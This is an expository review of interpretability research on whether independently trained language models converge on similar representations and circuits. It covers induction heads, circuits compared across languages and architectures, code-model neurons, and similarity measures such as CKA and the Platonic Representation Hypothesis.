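*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a line or circle to any group of symmetries. The extended theory is built from the same matrix representations that appear in networks trained to combine card shuffles, but here the symmetry is in the data, not the task. In Bach's chorales, for example, the statistics of major and minor chords stay roughly the same when one moves all the chords up or down together, or inverts them.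 Storan and colleagues predicted the arrangement of the chord vectors from this symmetry, and the average cosine similarity with the real vectors was 0.98. A transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91.

### Superficial and functional likeness

Even when a representation is regular, widely shared and easy to read, a model may not use it for the computation one would expect. Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round its circle of months, although small networks trained on modular addition do use circles to add.

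They showed this by moving activations from one prompt to another. When they put the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, activations from the question about August made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14 or, oddly, 114. Such transfers gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both correspond to March.

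The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain numbers. They work with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. At the position where the model produces its answer, the circle of months appears only several layers after the addition.

This result comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the periodic features tenfold to steer its answers, so other components probably contribute. Still, the result shows that two models could have identical circles of months and calculate dates in different ways, a difference that comparing the circles would not reveal.

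The experiments on numbers therefore distinguish three degrees of similarity between models. Spikes can come from frequencies alone. Separable remainders appear only if the model has learned something about how numbers are used. To show that two models use a feature in the same way, researchers have to intervene on it in both. Fu and colleagues came closer to such a test when they trained two of their models further on addition. The original model learned much faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers, which suggests that separable remainders help with arithmetic. But redrawing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them, so the experiment doesn't show that the remainders caused the difference.

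The frequency table is also a baseline for other comparisons between models. Fu and colleagues contrast their question with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns how similar models' representations are overall. Any measure of similarity can pick up patterns that both models learned from the statistics of their data. If a simple count of the corpus produces the same pattern, finding it in both models is very little evidence that they share a mechanism.

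## Copying and grammar circuits in models trained on different languages

Language models can continue a phrase that never occurred in their training corpus if it appeared earlier in the same text. They do this with induction heads, which are among the best-documented components that recur across models. A table of how often each number occurs can't copy phrases this way, though it can reproduce the spikes in number embeddings. Copying is useful in every language, while grammar differs between languages, so comparing the two is a good test of how far mechanisms depend on the corpus.

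### How two attention heads continue a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how a pair of attention heads in different layers completes a repeated sequence when given text such as *The cat sat on the mat. The cat*.

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at *sat* now also records that the previous token was *cat*.
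2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, operates at the end of the text, where the current token is *cat*. It attends to earlier positions that carry the record "preceded by *cat*", which in this text means *sat*.
3. The induction head copies *sat* to the end of the text and so raises its score as the next token.

The second head uses what the first one wrote. Olsson's team found such pairs in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A occurs again, the second head makes B a more likely prediction, whatever the two tokens are. Researchers can therefore detect induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice, since knowledge of real phrases doesn't help it predict the repeat.

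The team followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. In small attention-only models, ablation showed that the heads caused most of this improvement. In large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

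### What the training text must contain

Induction heads might recur only because all the corpora share some property. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) set out to identify that property in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of English web pages and controlled its frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by some token B. Reliability is how often B follows A again.

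They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations, and reliability mattered more than frequency. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, induction heads formed. With the figures swapped they did not, although completed repetitions made up 9% of the tokens in both cases. The researchers fitted a boundary on which the best head reaches half the maximum score:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

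At a frequency of 10%, the reliability has to be about 37%, and at a frequency of 1% it has to be about 89%.

Repetition alone did not produce induction heads. When Aoyama's team made each token statistically independent of the one before it, none formed by their main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures detected some similar behaviour. The skewed word frequencies and word categories of natural language made a difference only near the boundary. Induction heads therefore depend on training text in which neighbouring tokens are statistically related and pairs of tokens recur fairly reliably. Text in any human language should meet the first condition, and most documents repeat names and phrases, so we should expect induction heads in models trained on almost any natural corpus.

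The mix of documents can still change how soon induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to the induction heads of four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential examples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and even meaningless repeated strings. When they retrained the models, removing these examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had a negligible effect. But the heads eventually reached comparable scores in all the models.

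Training settings also affect the timing. Aoyama and colleagues could predict how many tokens a model needs before induction heads appear from the number of sequences in each weight update, $B$, and the length of each sequence, $C$:

$$N\propto B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With longer sequences, the heads emerged after fewer weight updates but more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer sequences slow the heads' emergence. Aoyama's team suggests that longer sequences contain more repetition but also make the right earlier token harder to find, so the net effect may depend on the task. If only one of two models has a circuit early in training, the other may still develop it later.

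### Separate English and Chinese models

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in models trained on different languages. They used GPT-2 small for English and a distilled version of CPM for Chinese, which have the same design and number of parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, was to finish sentences such as *Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to*, where the answer is *Mary*. The sentences have nearly the same structure in Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations.

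Other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that *Susan* occurs twice. A second group directs attention away from the repeated name, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. Zhang's team used path patching to look for this circuit in each model. The method replaces a head's output with its output on a slightly different sentence and measures how the model's answer changes.

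Both models had heads for all of these steps, in the same order, but they differed in one type of head. GPT-2 had negative name movers, which lower the scores of names. The Chinese model had a head that lowers the score of the repeated name and takes its input directly from the heads that detect the repetition.

The match is good evidence of convergence at the level of circuits, because the two models share neither a language nor a base model. It is weaker evidence about the exact components, because the researchers matched heads by role, using tests that earlier work had designed for GPT-2. Such tests are better at finding familiar roles than new ones. The Chinese model was also worse at the task, preferring the right name to the wrong one 84.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2.

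The one difference Zhang and colleagues found may have nothing to do with Chinese. They studied only one model per language, so the difference could be due to chance. They also note that earlier work had found the Chinese model's type of head in Pythia, which was trained mostly on English text.

### Several languages in one model

In a multilingual model, researchers can compare the same heads on two languages. Zhang's team gave BLOOM-560M the name task in English and Chinese and recorded how often each head was active. The correlation was 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. Part of the overlap between languages therefore comes from heads that are active in many tasks.

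English and Chinese grammar differ in the past tense. English needs *walked* in *Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked*, while Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, ablating the heads that copy the verb from the first sentence pushed the correct verb down the ranking of possible next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese.

The model also used extra components for English. Two heads that promote past-tense forms were active mainly on English. Ablating them raised present-tense verbs by an average of 83 places in the model's ranking of predictions but barely moved the correct past-tense verb, so the heads' main effect was to suppress the wrong form. The last few feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, mattered more. Without them, the model's accuracy at choosing the past over the present form in English fell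 from 97% to 47%, about chance, while the share of Chinese sentences with the correct verb as the top prediction fell only from 25% to 24%.

English and Spanish both have subject-verb agreement. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Ferrando and Costa-jussà found consistent circuits for it across the two languages within the model Gemma 2B, including a direction for singular and plural that does not depend on the language.

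Models can share word meanings between languages too. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, traced how this sharing develops over 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. In one example, they averaged the model's activations from translating the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, then inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then produces *moulin*, French for "mill", the inserted activations must carry the meaning in a form that works for French, even though they came from translations between other languages.

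For most language pairs, this worked about as well as asking the model to translate the word directly, or better, even at early checkpoints. There was little sign that the model first built separate concepts for each language and merged them later. The inserted meanings helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, which matches the order of their shares of the corpus. With only three output languages, other differences between them could produce the same order.

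Some of the improvement came from favouring one meaning of an ambiguous word, not from better translation. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over other languages, which use separate words for the two, favoured "lawyer". Körner's team found this by checking the outputs by hand, because it would raise an automatic accuracy score.

Representations shared across languages within one model are weaker evidence for the universality hypothesis than a match between separate models. EuroLLM uses the same weights for all its languages, and its corpus includes translated texts, so training directly rewards shared representations. A model trained only on Estonian might organise its concepts differently.

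### A different architecture on the same text

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did the reverse of Zhang's experiment. They kept the corpus and tokenizer the same and compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a similarly sized Mamba model, which has a running memory instead of attention. They trained SAEs on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

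| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect match appears even when the language model is the same and only the SAEs differ. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. The real effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and more complex features matched less well.

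Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba with a structure similar to the one in transformers. In the one step that differs, Mamba often uses a convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, to write information about a token into its memory at the next position. A copying circuit therefore doesn't require attention, though both models learned from the same English-heavy text.

### When two circuits count as the same

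Researchers usually describe a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. An obvious way to compare two circuits in the same model is to divide the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits that do the same job can score very low on this measure.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of edges that could do the name task with all other edges switched off. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every answer right. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two sets combined. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

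Both circuits came from the same network and performed the same task, so low overlap between circuits found under different conditions can't by itself show that the mechanism changed. But the two circuits were not independent backups, because removing either one from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though most of the other was still in place. The search also selected edges that could do the task alone, and the intact model may do it differently.

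High overlap can also mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated each attention head or feed-forward block as one unit, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits found for the same task by two search methods overlapped by only 0.23. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The shared components were mostly feed-forward blocks that many tasks need.

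Another criterion is transfer, which means finding a circuit on one set of inputs and testing it on another. Makou and colleagues used it to study copying in five Pythia models. The inputs were random words followed by a repeat of the first few. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

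The transfer tests did not support that conclusion. Adding the edges found in only one band to those found in every band improved performance almost as much on the other bands as on that band. In the four larger models, edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one band were stable when the team repeated the search. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

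Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that one task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. The table shows result counts for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

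| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The two studies had similar results for copying. In Rai's study, circuits transferred both ways between all nine pairs of sequence variants, and Makou's circuits for copying rare and common words were largely interchangeable. The studies differ mainly in what they varied. Makou's team changed the words and kept the form of the prompt, while most of the failures to transfer in Rai's study came from changing the form. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

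A circuit that works on two kinds of input may contain two mechanisms side by side, as Rai and colleagues demonstrated by mixing two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for addition and for matching objects to boxes failed on each other's inputs. A single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks worked on both, but its edges came almost entirely from the two separate circuits. Edge overlap would not have revealed which variants transferred, because its median was nearly the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and pairs that transferred in only one (0.55).

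Neither criterion applies directly to separately trained models, because an edge in GPT-2 has no fixed counterpart in CPM and the two models' activations use different axes. Researchers can instead intervene on the components with the same role in each model and check whether the outputs change in the same way. Zhang's path patching is a rough version of this. Ablation can understate a component's importance, because in GPT-2 backup heads partly compensate when researchers disable the main name movers.

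Rai's results also limit how far we can generalise from the English and Chinese circuits. In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer both ways between any of the seven pairs of name-task variants, so even the English circuit depends on sentence structure. A stricter comparison would involve training several models on each language, testing them all on the passive and three-person variants, and checking whether the English and Chinese circuits fail on the same variants.

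## Python and Rust inside two code models

Zhang's team compared its separate English and Chinese models on a single task, and neither language has a complete list of its constructions. A programming language's formal grammar, by contrast, lists every construct that a program can contain. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) used such lists to compare two code models on 58 constructs of Python and 57 of Rust, a stricter language. The models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, come from competing companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

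Wilam concludes that the two models have dedicated neurons for the same constructs, but differ in where those neurons are and how their number builds up from layer to layer. The paper describes this as universal content without universal computational organisation.

### Isolating the for loop

Both languages have a for loop, which repeats instructions for each item in a collection. In Python it might begin `for price in prices:` and in Rust `for price in prices {`. A neuron that is active on such a loop may be responding only to the word *for*. To distinguish a response to the loop from a response to the word, Wilam uses a method from an earlier paper, *CSP-Atlas* (2026).

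1. Write many prompts that all contain a for loop and vary everything else. The loop runs over a list, a dictionary, a range of numbers and so on, with 50 versions of each that differ in variable names, structure and surrounding code.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record what the feed-forward block of every layer adds to the residual stream at the last token. Each number in this output counts as a neuron, and a neuron is active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.
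3. Keep the neurons that are active whatever the loop runs over. Call this set $A$.
4. Repeat the procedure with prompts in which *for* appears but starts no loop, for example inside a comment, a string or a variable name. Call this set $B$, and remove it from $A$.

The neurons that remain are specific to the loop. Their share of the original set is the concept fraction:

$$\text{concept fraction}=\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}$$

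If 400 neurons are active on every loop and 360 of them are also active on the bare word, the concept fraction is 0.1.

### Which constructs have their own neurons

Wilam ranked the constructs by concept fraction in each model. The rank correlation between the two models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The table gives the average concept fraction for three groups of constructs.

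| Constructs | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords that form a complete statement, such as *import* and *break* | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other keywords, such as *for* and *if* | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-in functions and types, such as *print* and *list*, or their Rust counterparts | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

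The Python correlation is weaker evidence of agreement about individual constructs than its size suggests, because 34 of the 58 constructs are built-in functions and types, which score low in both models. If each model ranked all 24 keywords above all 34 built-ins but ordered the constructs within each group at random, the correlation would still average about 0.73. The models also disagree about the keywords. Qwen has far higher fractions for *import* and its group than for the other keywords, while DeepSeek has nearly equal fractions for both. In Rust, the three groups are much closer together, so the correlation of 0.673 probably reflects agreement about individual constructs.

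Some of that agreement could come from the prompts, since both models were given the same ones and the method uses only the last token. If the prompts for one construct tend to end differently from its bare-word prompts, that construct might have a high concept fraction in many networks, including untrained ones. Wilam's study includes no untrained models, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from training.

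Even a perfect correlation between the rankings would not show that the two models use the same circuits. Both could have many neurons for *import* and few for *print*, while one uses its *import* neurons to predict the name of a module and the other uses them to predict the end of the line.

One of Wilam's own results also suggests a difference in content, with Qwen linking some Rust terms in a way that DeepSeek may not. In layer 14 of Qwen, nine terms connected with types and traits (a trait is a set of abilities that a type can have, such as being copied) share many of their specific neurons. Their average overlap is 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of the same size. Wilam did not detect this cluster in DeepSeek. The test is somewhat circular because the grouping came from clustering the same data, so the cluster may not be real.

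### Layers and growth

The average concept fraction peaks roughly two thirds of the way up Qwen's 28 layers, around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32 layers, it peaks roughly a fifth of the way up, at layers 6 and 7 for both languages.

To measure circuit growth, Wilam counted all the neurons in set $A$ at each layer. The two models differ most clearly on six Python keywords that form complete statements, including *import*, *break* and *pass*. The circuits for these keywords jump in size at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen, but in DeepSeek they stay nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grow smoothly.

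Most other constructs do not show such a difference. Wilam also labeled every construct by the shape of its growth curve, and the two models' labels matched for 88.6% of Python constructs and 85.1% of Rust ones. The paper presents this as evidence of shared content, although the labels describe how circuits grow, not what they contain. By this measure, circuits build up in mostly the same way in both models, and the claim that the models differ depends on a small number of keywords.

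A more serious problem is that the published comparison relies on a single activity threshold, 0.5. Wilam first developed the method on a sparse model, in which most recorded values are exactly zero, and the main results held at thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5. Lower thresholds did not work for Qwen and DeepSeek, which are dense models in which almost every value is nonzero. At 0.001, nearly all neurons counted as active, and at 0.1, almost none were specific to a construct.

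The 0.5 threshold isn't equivalent across models, because the number of neurons that pass it depends partly on how large each model's activations are. Both models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it. If we doubled everything that the embeddings and blocks add to the stream, the predictions would stay the same, but many more neurons would pass 0.5.

This seems to matter here. DeepSeek's concept fraction peaks at layers 6 and 7, where its circuits for the six keywords contain hardly any neurons, so at least for those keywords the peak is a ratio of small numbers. In Qwen's late layers, the circuits for the same keywords include nearly every neuron. Wilam's code and data release, *Atlas2x2*, includes the active neurons at all three thresholds, so others could check how far the peaks move. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each layer,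 such as the most active 5% of neurons.

Other studies support a difference in location without using this threshold. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for layers where programs that do the same thing in different languages have similar activations and a probe cannot easily identify each token's grammatical role. They found these layers at 8 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In both models, grammatical detail is easy to read in the early layers, harder in the middle and easier again near the end. These stages come in the same order despite their different depths, so the models may share some of their organisation too.

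In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) searched for the components that make a model write Python or another language. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including Wilam's two. The layers of the components they found followed no common pattern. When the search could keep up to 12 components, one of 15 combinations of base model and language had a circuit that clearly beat random sets of components, and six did when the limit was 40.

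### Neurons shared by the two languages

Within each model, Wilam paired seven Python constructs or groups of constructs with Rust ones that play the same role. For each pair, the sharing fraction is the number of specific neurons the two have in common, divided by the size of the smaller of their two sets and averaged over layers.

| Role | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.525 | 0.340 |
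| Branching | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | 0.149 | 0.038 |

On average, the shared fraction is almost twice as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen, but the roles rank similarly in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Wilam counts a pair as shared if the fraction exceeds 10%, as it does for all seven pairs in DeepSeek and six in Qwen. A better threshold would be the overlap between constructs with unrelated roles, such as Python's *for* and Rust's *use*, because DeepSeek's higher figures might only mean that all its circuits overlap more.

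In Yin's ablation experiments, the amount of sharing also varied between models. Disabling the neurons most important for Python reduced Llama's success at writing JavaScript by 77.6%, but Qwen's by only 1.2%. Probes can find common information even where neurons differ. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) trained probes to read data types from a model's activations on Java or Python, then tested them on the other language. They found type representations common to both languages, even in code that never states its types.

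### Ablation and probes

Wilam tested whether the specific neurons matter, but only for Python in Qwen. If they do, setting them to zero should lower the probability of the correct next token more in prompts that contain the construct than in prompts that contain only the word. This difference should be larger than when the same number of random neurons are set to zero.

| Construct | Neurons removed | Effect on log-probability | Effect of random neurons |
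|---|---|---|---|
| *import* | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| *try* | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| *while* | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| *assert* | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| *for* | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| *break* | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear passes, function definitions and *for* as marginal, and *break* as a failure. The effects are small. For *import*, the probability of the correct token fell by about 5% more in real import statements than elsewhere. Wilam also reports each construct at the layer with the largest effect, so these are the most favourable figures. The effects of random ablations ranged from −0.066 to +0.066, and no real ablation had an effect that large, so noise could account for much of the pattern.

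Selecting neurons by activity alone may be part of the trouble. Yin and colleagues first selected neurons by how often they are active on each programming language. Disabling the supposed Python neurons in Llama reduced its success at Python by only 7.7%. They then also considered how strongly each neuron affects the model's errors. Disabling this larger set, still only 0.34% of all neurons, reduced success by 82.9%.

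Wilam's probes distinguished the real construct from the bare word for 24 Python keywords at every layer of Qwen, including the first, with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy. They succeeded even for constructs with too few specific neurons for ablation to have an effect. The information is therefore present long before the peak at layer 19, and much of it is in neurons below the threshold. Neither the probes nor the ablation tests covered DeepSeek, so the comparison between the models relies on the neuron counts.

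### Varying only the corpus

Qwen and DeepSeek differ in corpus, architecture, training settings and seed, and Wilam acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effects of these differences. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, according to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). Much of the code in both corpora probably comes from the same public repositories. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) suggests such overlap as one reason why programs written by different models look alike, and the overlap could also explain similarities inside the models.

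An experimenter could isolate the effect of the corpus by copying the design of the protein experiments, training models from several seeds on each of two corpora and keeping the architecture, tokenizer and number of tokens the same. Both corpora would have to include Python and Rust, but they could draw on different repositories or mix the languages in different proportions. Peaks that differed consistently between the corpora would make the corpus a likely cause of the gap Wilam found, while peaks in the same layers of every model would point to architecture or training settings. Training that many models is feasible, since *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports more than 1,000 training experiments across programming languages, though it studied performance, not mechanisms.

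In the closest experiment so far, *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, using five seeds for each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python, C, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and machine code. Parra compared the models by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similar two sets of activations are on the same inputs. In the last two thirds of the layers, Python models with different seeds scored 0.71 with one another, and C models scored 0.81. Python and C models scored only 0.50 with each other, so changing the corpus reduced similarity more than changing the seed alone. That score was also below the 0.67 between untrained networks. C and assembly models, whose corpora contained the same functions, scored 0.62.

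These scores describe how the models respond to English sentences, because Parra wanted to compare those responses with recordings of human brain activity. Models trained on Python and C might agree more when reading code. Besides the language, their training differed in the number of passes through the corpus (almost seven for Python, one for C) and in the programs each corpus contained.

Further training on one language may also make a model represent it less like other languages. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared activations on Python programs with those on equivalent Java, JavaScript and Go programs. The average CKA was 0.650 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.523 in a version with extra Python training. But it was 0.997 in the larger CodeLlama-13B, so model size may matter more than the extra Python training.

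Researchers could also compare code models using a causal test from work on natural language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models of the same design, each trained on only one language. They found a rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's, then inserted rotated English activations into the German model while it was completing a factual sentence. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. For code, researchers could use equivalent functions to fit a rotation from a Python-only model's activations to a Rust-only model's. They could then insert rotated activations from a Python loop into the Rust model and check whether it continues the code as if it were inside a loop.

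## Overall similarity between many independently trained models

Finding a circuit takes so much work that most studies compare only a few models. Computing a similarity score such as CKA takes much less work because it requires only the models' activations on the same inputs, and researchers can use it to compare hundreds of pairs. The score measures how closely two models match in which inputs they represent similarly. It doesn't identify the features responsible for the match or show whether either model uses them.

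### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It argues that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about it are like two shadows of one object, and a model that learns enough from either should learn much the same representation. The hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they grow larger and more capable.

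Huh and colleagues measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, they listed the $k$ other inputs with the closest activations in one model, $N_f(i)$, and did the same for the other model, $N_g(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and set $k$ to 10. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

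Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks were also more alike. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that two models shared on average 16% of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

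"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added, and predicting text amounts to a great many tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, large models are more likely to reach it, while small ones end up with different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple fits, and there are fewer of those.

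Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, based on the same co-occurrence statistics that arrange the months in a circle. In an idealised world where every image matches exactly one text, images and texts have identical co-occurrence statistics, and certain training methods would learn the same geometry from both. Real captions, however, leave out most of what is in a picture. Consistent with this, longer, more detailed captions gave higher agreement with vision models.

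The paper cautions that systems built for one narrow purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality, and that developers share preferences and hardware, which could make their models alike for social reasons. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the shared "Platonic" object would be, and similarity depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the models. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that even if models converge, people may not be able to interpret what the models share.

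### Calculating CKA by hand

Huh and colleagues chose nearest neighbours partly because their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. CKA uses every pair of inputs, including unrelated pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates. It is still one of the most widely used scores, and most of the later evidence depends on it.

To calculate the linear version, we put one model's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average. We do the same for the other model to get $Y$. Then

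$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose two invented models, each with two neurons, read four words:

| Word | Model A ($X$) | Model B ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| dog | 2, −1 | 1, −2 |
| car | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| bus | −2, −1 | −1, −2 |

Every column already averages zero, so

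$$X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator is $8^2+8^2=128$, the denominator is $\sqrt{272}\times\sqrt{272}=272$, and CKA is 0.47.

In both models, the first neuron separates animals from vehicles and the second separates words that begin with *c* from the others. A probe could read either property off either model. CKA would be 1 if model B were a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of model A. It is well below 1 because model A spreads the words out mainly by meaning and model B mainly by spelling. The nearest neighbour of *cat* is *dog* in model A and *car* in model B. None of the four words has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0.

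The score of 0.47 is no higher than we would expect by chance. If we pair the rows at random, so that model A's activations for *cat* might be matched with model B's for *bus*, the average CKA over all 24 possible pairings is 0.49.

### Convergence after correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this problem also affects comparisons between real models. When activations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, raw CKA is high even for unrelated data. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations are no more similar. The neighbour score's chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width.

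Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often report only the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher for the deeper models by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. They repeated this many times and found the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

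$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the threshold were 0.40, for example, a raw score of 0.55 would become 0.25.

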